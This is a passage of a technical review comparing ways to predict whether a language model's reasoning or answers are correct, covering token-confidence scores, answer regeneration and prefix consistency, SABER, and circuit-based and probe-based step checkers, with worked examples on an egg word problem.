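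Grünefeld and colleagues generated one trace per problem by greedy decoding, so they could not compare attempts at the same problem. They also did not control for trace length, which may affect the slope. Judging from their plots, they seem to have measured slope per token. If so, longer traces would tend to have flatter slopes even with the same overall decline in entropy. For example, a fall from 0.6 to 0.2 gives a slope of −0.004 per token over 100 tokens, but −0.001 over 400. A flatter slope was one of the signs of a wrong answer.

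Their most striking result is an AUROC of 0.801 from the first 300 tokens on GSM8K, which they interpret as early detection of errors. The signal could equally reflect the problem's difficulty, as with Bulut's four-token classifier, which did no better than chance at separating correct from incorrect answers to the same problem. Short GSM8K solutions may also be nearly complete by token 300.

### NeuralConf

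NeuralConf, by Liu and colleagues, uses a network that learns the useful patterns from data. The network is convolutional: it slides learned filters along the sequence, much as DeepConf slides its window. It takes the last 2,048 token confidences of a trace, without the text or the answer, and outputs a score between 0 and 1.

The NeuralConf experiments used three benchmarks, with 1,200 questions from each and 128 traces per question, all sampled from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model that Mallappa audited. Each set of questions was split into 600 for training, 300 for tuning the network and 300 for testing, so no question appeared in both training and testing. In the final test, votes were weighted by NeuralConf's scores.

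| Benchmark | Majority voting | NeuralConf |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 93.3% | 94.1% |
| MATH | 94.7% | 94.9% |
| MMLU (science and mathematics) | 81.7% | 82.4% |

The gains amount to about one or two questions out of 300. NeuralConf's AUROC advantage over DeepConf wasn't measured within individual problems. Splitting the data by question prevents the network from memorising particular questions, but the network can still learn the confidence patterns typical of hard ones.

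Liu and colleagues also didn't compare NeuralConf with length alone. NeuralConf's AUROC generally rose as its input grew from 4 to 2,048 values. They attribute this to patterns spread along the trace, but a longer input also reveals more about the trace's length. Traces of 500 and 1,500 tokens both fill an input of the last 64 values, but both need padding when the input holds 2,048. The network might detect where the padding ends, even though a mask excludes padded positions from its final average.

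Two of their other results suggest that trace length doesn't fully explain the signal in token confidence. NeuralConf still separated right from wrong traces among those with at least 2,048 values, which needed no padding. Windows of only 64 tokens, which can't show a trace's length directly, were also more informative near the end of the trace than earlier. Confidence in those windows could still vary with length or difficulty, so a test that compares traces for the same problem and controls for length would be more convincing.

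### Testing for length and difficulty together

Mallappa and Althoubi both recommend reporting length alone beside any new score. A proper test needs three checks on the same set of finished traces:

1. Rank the traces from shortest to longest, and see whether the new score does better.
2. Remove the part of the score that length explains, or compare only traces of similar length.
3. Compare right and wrong answers to the same problem.

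A test of a confidence score has to hold trace length and problem fixed at the same time. For example, a score could equal 10 minus the problem's difficulty minus the trace's length in thousands of tokens. Among 3,000-token traces, it gives 6 to those on an easy problem (difficulty 1) and 2 to those on a hard one (difficulty 5), so it predicts correctness at equal length. Among attempts at one problem, it favours shorter traces, so it predicts correctness within problems too. But it gives the same number to any two 3,000-token attempts at the same problem, and only a test that holds both length and problem fixed would show that it contains no information beyond difficulty and length.

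## Regenerating all or part of the reasoning

A score computed from a finished trace can only use what the model wrote in that trace. Running the model again gives new evidence by showing whether it reaches the same answer. The new run can start from the question, as in majority voting, or from partway through an existing trace.

### Vote share and semantic entropy

Whole-answer regeneration gives two simple scores: the winning answer's vote share, and semantic entropy, the measure from *Semantic Uncertainty* that groups answers by meaning. If five runs on the egg problem give three votes for 18 and two for 26, the winner's share is 0.6, and the semantic entropy is

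−0.6 log 0.6 − 0.4 log 0.4 = 0.67

For numbers, a program can do the grouping. For free text, a language model has to judge which answers mean the same thing.

Entropy also depends on how the losing votes are spread. If the votes had split 3–1–1, the winner's share would still be 0.6, but the entropy would be 0.95.

In *When Models Hesitate*, Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026) call the entropy of the sampled answers "answer instability". They sampled five answers to each of 130 prompts from each of four OpenAI and Anthropic models at temperature 0.7. Entropy predicted errors in the majority answer with an AUROC of 0.643 for GPT-4o, 0.750 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 0.793 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.799 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

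The results are less encouraging when separated by type of task. The AUROC was 0.680 on GSM8K problems, 0.656 on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, and 0.963 on prompts with a formatting rule, such as writing a sentence without digits. In the formatting tasks, however, the "answer" is the result of a program that checks whether the output obeys the rule. Anyone who has that program can check the output directly and doesn't need the score. The other two figures come from comparing different questions, so they partly reflect which questions are hard.

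Arana and colleagues also conclude that semantic entropy does no better than their measure. But they implemented semantic entropy by matching normalised answers exactly, which they acknowledge is functionally the same as answer instability on these tasks. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about free text, where grouping answers by meaning matters most.

### When every run repeats the mistake

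If all five runs leave out the baking, as trace B did, $26 has a vote share of 1 and an entropy of 0, the best possible scores. More samples won't reveal the error if the model nearly always makes it.

These scores can't improve a vote either. If each trace's vote is weighted by its answer's share, an answer with *n* of the *N* votes gets a total of *n* × *n*/*N*, so the most common answer still wins. Entropy gives one number per question, so it can't favour any answer. Overturning a wrong majority requires evidence that a less common answer is better supported.

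### Cutting the trace at three quarters

Prefix consistency is an attempt to find such evidence. Iwase and colleagues cut each trace after the first 75% of its tokens and have the model write the rest again. The original answer and the regenerated ones form a group. With K regenerations per trace, the score of an answer within its group is

prefix consistency = number of times the answer appears / (K + 1)

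Iwase and colleagues use K = 1 in their main experiments. With this setting, an answer that reappears scores 1, and two different answers score 1/2 each. Each vote's weight is the score raised to the power 1 (linear), 2 (quadratic) or 3 (cubic). Under cubic weights, a reproduced answer counts eight times as much as an answer that appears once, which has a weight of 1/8.

Suppose three traces end in the answers A, B and B, and regenerate as A, C and A. (The letters stand for answers here, not for the two egg traces.)

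| Original answer | Regenerated answer | Cubic votes |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | A: 1 |
| B | C | B: 0.125, C: 0.125 |
| B | A | B: 0.125, A: 0.125 |
| **Total** | | A: 1.125, B: 0.25, C: 0.125 |

Plain voting on the original answers picks B by two votes to one, but the cubic vote picks A by a wide margin because A is the only answer that survived regeneration.

Linear weights also pick A here, with 1.5 against 1 for B and 0.5 for C. Each total is half the number of times that answer appears among the six, so linear weighting is the same as an ordinary vote over all six answers pooled together. Only the steeper weights give an answer extra credit for reappearing in the same group.

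### The two-answer theorem

Iwase and colleagues prove that this method can find the right answer even when most samples are wrong. Their theorem makes these assumptions:

- The problem has only two possible answers, one right and one wrong.
- The groups are independent and follow the same probabilities.
- A right answer reappears with probability *r*, a wrong one with a lower probability *s*, and *s* is above zero.
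- The number of traces grows without limit.

If π is the share of original answers that are right, the weighted vote settles on the right answer exactly when

π > s / (r + s)

The proof, in outline, compares the groups whose two answers match. A group with two different answers gives both the same weight, so it doesn't affect the result. Groups with the right answer twice make up π × r of the total, and groups with the wrong answer twice make up (1 − π) × s. The right answer wins if π × r is larger.

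On FrontierScience-Olympiad, a set of difficult science problems, the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B reproduced 66.0% of its right answers and 22.3% of its wrong ones. At these rates, the weighted vote would need more than 0.223/(0.660 + 0.223), or about 25%, of the samples to be right, while plain voting needs more than 50%. This is only an illustration, because the calculation puts averages over 73 problems into a formula for one idealised problem.

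Assuming only two possible answers, one right and one wrong, also means that every wrong answer that changes must become right. If 30% of the original answers were right, the regenerated ones would be right 0.30 × 0.660 + 0.70 × 0.777 = 74% of the time. No increase this large occurred in the experiments, where regenerated answers were about as accurate as the originals in most settings.

If regeneration leaves accuracy unchanged, the advantage in the two-answer case disappears, because as many traces switch from right to wrong as from wrong to right. Removing equal numbers from both sides doesn't change which side is larger, so the threshold returns to 50%, whatever the reproduction rates.

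### When there are several wrong answers

The method can still beat plain voting on real problems, because wrong answers can change into other wrong answers. Suppose 30% of the samples are right, 40% share one wrong answer, and the rest are scattered. Keep the reproduction rates of 66.0% and 22.3%, and assume that regeneration doesn't change how common each answer is. Then:

- The right answer appears twice in 19.8% of groups and once in 20.4%. Its cubic total is 0.198 + 0.204/8 = 0.224 per group.
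- The common wrong answer appears twice in 8.9% of groups and once in 62.2%. Its cubic total is 0.089 + 0.622/8 = 0.167 per group.

The right answer wins, even though plain voting and linear weights would both pick the wrong one. Linear weights would give 0.30 to the right answer and 0.40 to the wrong one.

A second theorem covers cases like this. If answers that appear only once get no weight, the vote settles on the right answer as long as groups in which the right answer appears twice outnumber those in which any particular wrong answer appears twice. Iwase and colleagues checked this condition on problems where a model gave both right and wrong answers. It held for 36% to 100% of them, depending on the model and benchmark.

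### Results for five models

The experiments tested five open-weight models with 9 to 120 billion parameters on FrontierScience-Olympiad and three mathematics competitions. Right answers reappeared more often than wrong ones in all 20 combinations of model and benchmark. The gap ranged from 7.4 percentage points for Nemotron2-9B on the science problems to 60.3 for Nemotron3-30B on the Brumo 2025 competition.

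With one regeneration, the within-problem AUROC follows directly from the gap:

AUROC = (1 + r − s) / 2

The rates of 66.0% and 22.3% give an AUROC of 0.72. In 15 of the 20 settings, prefix consistency had the highest AUROC of the six scores compared, with values from 0.63 to 0.80. DeepConf's tail confidence had a higher AUROC for GPT-OSS-120B on two of the mathematics competitions, as did P(True) for Nemotron2-9B on three benchmarks. Prefix consistency's lowest AUROC was 0.537, for Nemotron2-9B on the science problems, where P(True) reached 0.620.

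The results for Ministral3-14B show why a score that doesn't depend on token probabilities can be useful. DeepConf's tail confidence had an AUROC of 0.349 to 0.421 for this model, so wrong traces tended to have higher confidence than right ones. Prefix consistency had an AUROC of 0.652 to 0.759.

In the AUROC comparison, however, prefix consistency always uses a second answer to rate a trace, while the rival scores don't use one. When the right answer is also the model's most common answer, a second run is likely to reach it wherever the run begins. If the trace were cut at 0%, an answer's reproduction rate would equal its vote share, so vote share was the natural baseline, but the comparison didn't include it.

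Trace length is also missing. A quarter of a 16,000-token trace is 4,000 tokens, compared with 1,000 for a 4,000-token trace, so the model has more tokens in which to change its reasoning. Since wrong traces tend to be longer, length alone could produce part of the gap between right and wrong answers.

Within-problem AUROC leaves out problems where the model was wrong every time, and in some of those it may have repeated the same mistake.

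### Tokens saved

Comparing voting methods at a fixed token budget is fairer, because plain voting can use the same tokens to generate extra traces. In theory, cutting a trace at 75% of its length and regenerating the rest once takes 1.25 times as many tokens as the original trace. The actual figure was 1.25 to 1.34 times for four of the models and about 1.5 to 1.6 times for Ministral3-14B.

With a million tokens per problem, cubic weights raised GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy on FrontierScience-Olympiad from 49.5% to 50.8%. Some weaker models gained more. For example, quadratic weights raised Ministral3-14B's accuracy on AIME 2025 from 53.5% to 59.5%.

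In the headline result, prefix consistency uses a median of 4.6 times fewer tokens than plain voting, and up to 21 times fewer, to reach 99% of the improvement that plain voting eventually achieves over a single sample. This target favours any method with a small advantage, because plain voting needs far more tokens for the last part of the improvement. For GPT-OSS-120B on the science problems, plain voting used 107,000 tokens to reach 90% of the improvement (an accuracy of about 48.4%) and 2.5 million to reach 99% (about 49.8%). Prefix consistency needed about half as many tokens to reach 90% and a twentieth as many to reach 99%.

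Prefix consistency saves no tokens when plain voting leaves little room for improvement. On AIME 2025, plain voting with Nemotron3-30B levels off at 96.7%, and prefix consistency needed more tokens than plain voting to get close to that. A simpler method, which stops sampling once one answer is far enough ahead, needed only 21% of plain voting's tokens there. But this stopping rule missed the 99% target in two of the 12 settings in the main comparison, while prefix consistency with cubic weights reached it in all 12. Nobody has yet tested weighting votes by prefix consistency and stopping when the weighted lead is large enough.

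### Moving the cut

Iwase and colleagues also tried earlier cuts with GPT-OSS-20B.

| Benchmark | Share of trace kept | Right answers that reappear | Wrong answers that reappear | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 75% | 87.8% | 42.6% | 0.726 |
| AIME 2025 | 50% | 78.6% | 28.6% | 0.750 |
| AIME 2025 | 25% | 73.0% | 17.1% | 0.780 |
| FrontierScience-Olympiad | 75% | 55.4% | 14.0% | 0.707 |
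| FrontierScience-Olympiad | 50% | 48.1% | 8.6% | 0.697 |
| FrontierScience-Olympiad | 25% | 45.0% | 5.9% | 0.696 |

Keeping less of the trace makes both right and wrong answers less likely to reappear. On AIME 2025, the drop is larger for wrong answers, so the score improves. The score barely changes on the science problems.

A better score doesn't necessarily give a better vote for the same number of tokens. Cutting at 25% and regenerating three times uses about 3.25 times as many tokens as a single trace. With a budget of 250,000 tokens per problem, that version did worse than plain voting on all three mathematics competitions, whereas the default beat plain voting on all four benchmarks. With larger budgets, it did best on the science problems, scoring 56.2% at five million tokens compared with 54.5% for the default. The sweep covers only one model.

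### Wrong answers that settle early

Prefix consistency relies on wrong answers being less stable than right ones, but Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found in *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* that this isn't always so. They cut traces at many points and sampled continuations from each. The *stability* of a trace at a given point is the share of continuations from there that end in the same answer as the original trace. Plotting stability against position shows when the answer became settled. For some wrong answers, stability rose early in the trace.

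Both findings can be true because Iwase and colleagues report averages, while the stability curves describe individual traces. Even in the averages, 14% to 62% of wrong answers, depending on the setting, reappeared and so passed the test.

Suppose that a model is right 20% of the time on some type of problem, and that 66.0% of right answers and 22.3% of wrong ones reappear, as above. Out of 100 answers, about 13 right ones and 18 wrong ones would reappear. Reappearing raises the chance that an answer is right from 20% to about 43%, so it is useful evidence when deciding whether to trust that answer, but the answer is still more likely to be wrong.

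Right answers can also be unstable. Bachmann and colleagues use the term *potential* for the share of continuations that reach the correct answer, which for a right trace is the same as its stability. In some right traces the potential stayed near zero until the end, usually because the model guessed. This happened in 20% of the right traces they analysed from Qwen2.5-1.5B on AIME 2024, but in none from the much larger Qwen3-32B. If such a guess comes after the cut, prefix consistency will usually give the right answer a low score. This makes the score worse at predicting whether answers are right, though a low score is arguably fair for reasoning that ended in a guess.

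Where the trace is cut also matters. Many correct traces, including 41% of those from Qwen3-0.6B, contained what Bachmann and colleagues call tangents, where the potential drops sharply before recovering. Cutting a trace in the middle of a tangent would make it look unreliable even though it later recovered.

On average, though, the potential of traces that end in the right answer can't fall as more of the trace is kept. Bachmann and colleagues use Bayes' rule to prove that if a trace is going to end in the right answer, its next token on average makes that answer more likely. The same argument works for any other final answer. This explains why both reproduction rates in the table above rise with the share of the trace kept, and why a very late cut is useless, since almost every answer then reappears.

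A model can also reproduce individual steps without reaching a correct answer. In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) regenerated up to 20 steps per trace, with ten continuations for each, and had a model judge whether the continuations were consistent with the original step. QwQ-32B's average consistency was 0.787 on AIME problems, of which it got 86.9% right, and 0.700 on Humanity's Last Exam, of which it got 11.2% right. The aim was to compare a model's confidence with its wording, not to predict correctness, but the small difference in consistency suggests that a model can repeat its steps fairly reliably on problems it can't solve.

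### SABER: telling the model it was wrong

*SABER* (Cheng, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model keeps its answer after it is given a false objection, whereas ordinary regeneration lets the model continue undisturbed. The goal is to stop the model from reasoning longer than it needs to.

Whenever the model writes "Wait", the software makes two branches from the trace so far. The neutral branch continues with a request to summarize and give the answer. The adversarial branch continues with "I think my previous reasoning was incorrect" and asks for a corrected answer. The model completes each branch four times, using at most ten tokens each time, too few for further reasoning.

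The first part of the stability score compares the two sets of answers:

semantic consistency = Σ min(count in neutral, count in adversarial) / Σ max(count in neutral, count in adversarial)

Suppose the neutral branch gives 18, 18, 18 and 26, and the adversarial branch gives 18, 18, 26 and 26. Between the two branches, the smaller counts of 18 and 26 are 2 and 1, and the larger counts are 3 and 2, so the consistency is (2 + 1)/(3 + 2) = 0.6.

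The second part compares the average confidence in the two branches, computed from token probabilities:

confidence stability = exp(−3 × |difference in average confidence|)

If the averages are 0.95 and 0.85, this gives exp(−0.3) = 0.74. The final score is a weighted average of the two parts. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, it is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.74 = 0.64. This is below the 0.95 threshold used for the Qwen3 models, so the model keeps reasoning.

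At the reported thresholds and weights, the software can stop the model only if both branches give exactly the same set of answers. Changing a single answer lowers the consistency from 1 to 0.6, which is more than the confidence part can offset. However, the answers within a branch don't have to agree. If both branches split evenly between 18 and 26, consistency is still 1, although the model clearly hasn't settled on one answer.

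On three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, SABER cut tokens by 30.2% to 39.8%, and the test completions made up only 3.8% of all tokens on average. Accuracy rose slightly, for example from 75.7% to 76.0% for Qwen3-8B. But Cheng and colleagues chose the weights separately for each model and dataset, and this choice affected accuracy. On OlympiadBench, Qwen3-8B scored 61.5% with the best weights, 58.8% with equal weights, and 59.0% with full reasoning.

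SABER decides when a model should stop reasoning, and its test results don't include a measure of how well the stability score separates right answers from wrong ones. On OlympiadBench, the two branches agreed more as correct traces progressed but kept disagreeing in incorrect traces. But Cheng and colleagues warn that relying on consistency alone can stop a model at a stable wrong answer. A model that has misread the question may well defend its answer against a vague objection.

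### The price of a full curve

A single regeneration shows only whether an answer came back once. Measuring how stability changes along a trace takes far more. If a trace has T tokens and the model writes N continuations from each of M points, the total is roughly

N × M × T / 2

because the average continuation covers half the trace. With 128 continuations from each of 20 points, a 10,000-token trace requires about 12.8 million tokens. Regenerating its last quarter once takes about 2,500.

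Taking fewer continuations makes the curve noisier, and halving the error takes four times as many continuations. If an answer's true reproduction rate at some point is 66%, the typical error of an estimate is about 11 percentage points with 20 continuations and 5 with 80.

In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) reduce the computation needed by using neighbouring points. They collected 1.77 billion tokens of resampled reasoning from two 8-billion-parameter models on 100 multiple-choice questions. With hundreds of continuations per point, most of the jumps in each answer's probability disappeared. The probabilities stayed nearly flat for long stretches, separated by a few *forking points* where they changed suddenly, sometimes after a single token.

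Their statistical model takes advantage of this pattern in three stages:

1. An algorithm looks for points where the mix of answers changes abruptly and divides the trace there.
2. Within each stretch, the model combines the answer counts from nearby points, giving closer points more weight.
3. Cross-validation chooses the settings by holding back part of the data and checking how well the rest predicts it.

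With five continuations sampled at every fourth token, smoothing helped about as much as taking five times as many samples. The factor fell to 3.3 with 30 continuations, and smoothing gave no gain with 100.

The savings are smallest at the largest forks, where accuracy matters most, and the smoothed estimates there were slightly worse than the raw ones. The model's 90% intervals were also too narrow, containing the observed value only 48% to 64% of the time on the questions used to develop the model.

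Bigelow and colleagues did not test whether the curves predict correct answers. Smoothing also can't reduce the compute needed for prefix consistency in its usual form, because smoothing needs neighbouring points and each trace is cut only once.

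## Graphs of the model's internal computation

Regenerating a trace shows how stable its answer is, but a checker with white-box access can directly examine the network's computation as the model writes each step. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues, 2026) introduces Circuit-based Reasoning Verification (CRV), which graphs the computation at each step and predicts from the graph whether the step is correct. The paper presents CRV as a tool for studying errors because it is far too slow for everyday checking.

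### Activations and transcoders

A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, which it updates layer by layer. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the model used in the CRV experiments, has 32 layers and uses lists of 4,096 numbers. In each layer, attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and then a multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms each token's list separately.

The activations, or values computed along the way, are hard to read because a single number often responds to several unrelated ideas. A transcoder is a more readable substitute for one MLP. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, trained transcoders to imitate an MLP's output by way of a much longer list of *features*, nearly all of which are zero for any given token. In CRV, each transcoder has 131,072 features and keeps only the 128 largest. Leaving out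 constant terms, the calculation is

features = the 128 largest values of ReLU(W₁ × input), with all others set to 0

output = W₂ × features

where W₁ and W₂ are grids of learned weights and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. With so few features active, a person can look at the texts that activate one of them and often find a label for it, such as "multiplication".

### From features to an attribution graph

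An attribution graph records how the active features contributed to one another and to the model's output on a particular text. The graphs described earlier link one written step to another, whereas this kind links features inside the network. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, define the weight of each arrow as

contribution = activation of the earlier feature × weight connecting it to the later one

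Suppose that the model has written "13" in the egg problem and that a "subtract next" feature receives these contributions:

- 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 from a feature for eggs used in baking
- 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 from a feature for eggs left over
- 1 × (−0.4) = −0.4 from a feature for prices
- 0.2 from an error node

They add up to 1.5, which pushes the model towards writing a minus sign. An error node represents the part of an MLP's output that the transcoder failed to reproduce. With these errors added back and the attention pattern held fixed, the altered model behaves exactly like the original, but only on the text in question, as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes.

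### CRV on one step

Take the step "13 − 4 = 9". CRV processes it as follows:

1. **Replace.** The software swaps each MLP for its transcoder.
2. **Trace.** Starting at the step's last token, it takes up to ten of the most probable next tokens and traces the contributions to them backwards, through at most 4,096 features.
3. **Prune.** It keeps the nodes and arrows that account for about 80% of the influence on the output.
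4. **Measure.** It turns the graph into a fixed list of numbers.
5. **Classify.** A set of small decision trees, trained on labelled steps, estimates from these numbers whether the step is wrong.

The numbers fall into three groups.

| Group | Examples | What it might reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Global statistics | Number of active features; probability of the top next token; entropy | A complicated or uncertain computation |
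| Node statistics | Average and highest activation; influence of error nodes; active features per layer | One feature dominating, or a computation the transcoders capture badly |
| Topology | Density; hubs; disconnected parts; shortest path from the question to the output | Information from the question failing to reach the output |

Density is the number of arrows divided by the number possible. A graph with five nodes can have up to 5 × 4 = 20 arrows, so one with five nodes and eight arrows has a density of 0.4.

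At the last token of "13 − 4 = 9", the model is predicting what comes after the 9, so the graph includes the computation that produced the 9 only to the extent that it also affects the next token. Zhao and colleagues are therefore speaking loosely when they call the graph an execution trace of the step.

### Detecting wrong steps

The experiments used randomly generated Boolean expressions, such as "(True or False) and True", arithmetic expressions with single-digit numbers, and GSM8K. A larger Llama model labelled every step. For the two generated tasks, Zhao and colleagues kept only the labels that a program confirmed. They also discarded everything after a trace's first error, because it's unclear whether a correct calculation on a wrong number should count as correct.

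Some baselines use next-token probabilities, as in DeepConf, or the raw scores they are computed from (the "energy" method). Others track how activations change from layer to layer or train a simple classifier, known as a probe, on them. None of the baselines judges the written text. The table gives AUROC for a selection.

| Method | Boolean | Arithmetic | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest next-token probability | 0.588 | 0.619 | 0.549 |
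| Energy | 0.511 | 0.765 | 0.626 |
| Change across layers (CoE-C) | 0.510 | 0.694 | 0.536 |
| Linear probe | 0.529 | 0.542 | 0.559 |
| CRV | 0.759 | 0.925 | 0.702 |
| *Share of steps that are wrong* | *0.2%* | *1.2%* | *6.6%* |

CRV wins on every task. It also learns from labelled steps, which only the probes among the baselines do.

Errors are so rare that, even on arithmetic, most of the steps CRV flags would be correct. To catch 95% of wrong steps, it has to flag 37.09% of correct ones. Out of 10,000 arithmetic steps, it would catch 114 of the 120 errors and wrongly flag about 3,660 correct steps.

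### A signal before the step begins

Zhao and colleagues also traced the graph from the last token of the previous step, before the model had written any of the step being tested. AUROC fell to 0.860 on arithmetic and 0.687 on Boolean expressions, and was practically unchanged on GSM8K at 0.703. Much of the signal is therefore present before the model writes the error. The model may already have a faulty plan, but the graph could also reflect how hard the next step is or how long the text is so far. A longer text has more tokens at which features can be active, and CRV uses the number of active features as an input.

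CRV still outperformed the baselines on arithmetic problems with a fixed number of operators (5, 7 or 10), which controls for one kind of difficulty. But the comparison has no baseline that uses only text length or step position, and the AUROCs pool steps from different problems.

The shape of the graph seems to matter less than the other measurements. Removing the topology group lowered AUROC on arithmetic from 0.925 to 0.909. Removing the global statistics lowered it to 0.896, and removing the node statistics to 0.883.

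### Training on one task and testing on another

| Trained on | Boolean | Arithmetic | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 0.759 | 0.696 | 0.444 |
| Arithmetic | 0.616 | 0.925 | 0.570 |
| GSM8K | 0.458 | 0.551 | 0.702 |
| All three | 0.652 | 0.905 | 0.706 |

A CRV classifier trained on one task is much less accurate on another. One trained on Boolean expressions does worse than chance on GSM8K, and vice versa. Zhao and colleagues conclude that errors in different tasks have different computational signatures. They may be right, but the tasks also differ in the length and style of their text, which could change a graph's typical density or number of features even for correct steps. A classifier trained on all three tasks does nearly as well as the single-task classifiers on arithmetic and GSM8K, but not on Boolean expressions.

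### Two corrected errors

Detection results can't show whether a feature helps to cause an error or merely accompanies it. To test for cause, Zhao and colleagues changed individual features while the model was running, and they report two cases.

In the first, Llama had to evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). It correctly wrote 5 + 9 = 14 but then multiplied too early, writing 7 × 14 = 98, and finished with 105. CRV flagged the multiplication, and in the graph for that step, a last-layer feature associated with multiplying was highly active. When Zhao and colleagues reran the model with this feature held at zero, it wrote 14 + 7 = 21 and got the correct answer, 147.

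The second expression was −(5 + (4 × 9)). Llama reached 41 but then calculated −1 − 41 = −42. When a multiplication feature was amplified, the model instead wrote −1 × 41 = −41.

The intervention is evidence that the multiplication feature influenced what the model wrote. If another part of the network had caused the model to multiply in the first case, the feature might have been active without affecting the result, and suppressing it would have changed nothing. However, a feature in the last layer acts almost directly on the output, so holding it at zero may be much like forbidding the word "multiply". Zhao and colleagues don't say how many interventions they tried, and they report no control with an unrelated feature.

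The CRV paper presents the two cases as evidence that CRV's structural signatures are involved in causing errors. But each intervention changed only one feature's activation, and neither tested whether a graph's density or hubs affect the answer.

### ReProbe

Training a small classifier directly on the activations, without transcoders or graphs, requires much less computation. *ReProbe* (Ni, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2025) uses the activations from all layers for every token in a step. A network with fewer than 10 million weights combines them, averages over the step, and outputs the probability that the step is correct. The language model stays unchanged.

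The training set contains about 32,000 traces on mathematics problems. Either DeepSeek-R1 or the model that wrote the traces labelled each step. The labelling model had the correct answer in its prompt, so even the self-labelled version needs an answer key during training.

The main baselines were process reward models, separate language models trained to score reasoning steps. The table shows how well each method detected wrong steps by Qwen3-8B, measured by the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPR). Unlike AUROC, AUPR has a chance level roughly equal to the share of steps that are wrong.

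| Method | Size | Mathematics | Planning and general questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | – | 0.129 | 0.368 |
| Probability of the step's text | – | 0.174 | 0.418 |
| Best process reward model | 7 billion | 0.514 | 0.595 |
| ReProbe, self-labelled | under 10 million | 0.498 | 0.667 |

ReProbe nearly matches the best reward model on mathematics and beats it on the other subjects, although both were trained on mathematics. In *Verifying language model reasoning from the inside out* (2026), an article from MBZUAI, the university where part of the team works, Artem Shelmanov says this is because confidence is much the same across subjects. CRV's classifiers transferred far less well.

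No experiment compares the two methods directly, but both teams tested on GSM8K, and about 6% of steps were wrong in both tests. CRV's AUPR was 0.143 and ReProbe's was 0.673. The gap is very large, although the models and labels differed and Ni and colleagues kept the steps after the first error, which may be easier to recognize as wrong. Even a linear version of ReProbe reached 0.614, compared with 0.080 for the linear probe in the CRV study. That probe used one layer at a time, and its best layer for GSM8K was the token embeddings, which the model looks up before any computation. CRV's lead over probes may therefore be due more to the weakness of those probes than to the value of graphs.

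Better detection of wrong steps doesn't always lead to better answers. Ni and colleagues had Qwen3-8B write ten traces per question and used the self-labelled ReProbe to choose one. On GSM8K, the chosen answer was right 96.1% of the time, compared with 97.6% for majority voting, but ReProbe did better than voting on two sets of general and science questions (88.1% against 86.6%, and 95.8% against 92.5%). For Qwen3-1.7B with its thinking mode on, ReProbe's average accuracy over five benchmarks was 60.6%, the same as choosing by token probability.

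### Cost and fidelity

CRV's 32 transcoders have about 34 billion weights in total, compared with 8 billion in Llama, the model they help to explain. Each transcoder has two matrices of 4,096 × 131,072 weights, or about 1.07 billion weights. Training them took 32 high-end GPUs and 10 billion tokens of text, and CRV must then build a separate graph for every step of every trace.

ReProbe took about four GPU-hours to train. Its paper gives the labelling cost as about $200 in one place and more than $2,000 in another. ReProbe scored 500 MATH samples in 13 to 14 seconds, while the larger reward models took between 34 seconds and nearly six minutes. MBZUAI's reported 2.6-to-25-fold speed-up comes from this comparison, but one smaller reward model took only 17 seconds. Both ReProbe and CRV must be trained separately for each language model.

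A graph of the replacement can also misrepresent the original model. Ameisen and colleagues replaced the MLPs in an 18-layer model with a transcoder whose features can each contribute to several layers. Without error correction, the replacement's top next token matched the original's only 50% of the time, on texts chosen to exclude easy predictions. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports a 98.7% match for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, so the figure depends heavily on the model and the texts. Zhao and colleagues show that their training loss levelled off but don't report a match rate.

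Error nodes make the output match the model's, but they don't explain the missing computation. In one example from Ameisen and colleagues, features carried 61% of the prompt's influence on the output when the graph was built with the elaborate transcoders, but only 37% when it was built with the single-layer kind that CRV uses.

Because these graphs hold attention fixed, they can also leave out how the model selected information from the prompt. Ameisen and colleagues asked a model when the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph traced the answer "B" to a feature for text that follows "(B)", but didn't show how the model had picked out 1945. If a model takes the wrong number from a word problem, the graph could omit the cause for the same reason.

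CRV's results come from a single 8-billion-parameter model. *CodeCircuit* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applied the approach to lines of code and also found differences between the graphs of correct and incorrect lines, but it used an even smaller model, Gemma-2-2B. Zhao and colleagues left reasoning models out of the CRV experiments because search and backtracking would make single steps harder to study. CRV has therefore not been tested on the long traces that most other verification methods were designed for.

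## Correct answers with invalid reasoning, and the reverse

CRV and ReProbe predict whether a single step is correct, while most other methods predict whether the final answer is correct. Correct steps and correct answers usually occur together, but the more exceptions there are, the less we can learn about the answer by checking the reasoning.

### The four combinations

The egg problem, whose answer is $18, gives an example of each combination.

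| Trace | Answer | Example | Verdict of a perfect step checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | Right | 16 − 3 = 13, 13 − 4 = 9, 9 × 2 = 18. The answer is $18. | Accept |
| Invalid | Right | 16 − 3 = 12, 12 − 4 = 9, 9 × 2 = 18. The answer is $18. | Reject, although the answer is right |
| Invalid | Wrong | 16 − 3 = 13, 13 − 4 = 8, 8 × 2 = 16. The answer is $16. | Reject |
| Valid | Wrong | 16 − 3 = 13, 13 − 4 = 9, 9 × 2 = 18. The answer is $16. | Accept, unless it also compares the answer with the last step |

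In the second row, the checker is right about the reasoning, but scoring against an answer key would make its verdict a false alarm. Finding real errors in the reasoning can therefore lower a method's AUROC.

Scores based on wording don't measure whether the steps are valid. None of these four traces contains a hedge, so a hedge count would be zero for all four.

### Word problems that a program can check

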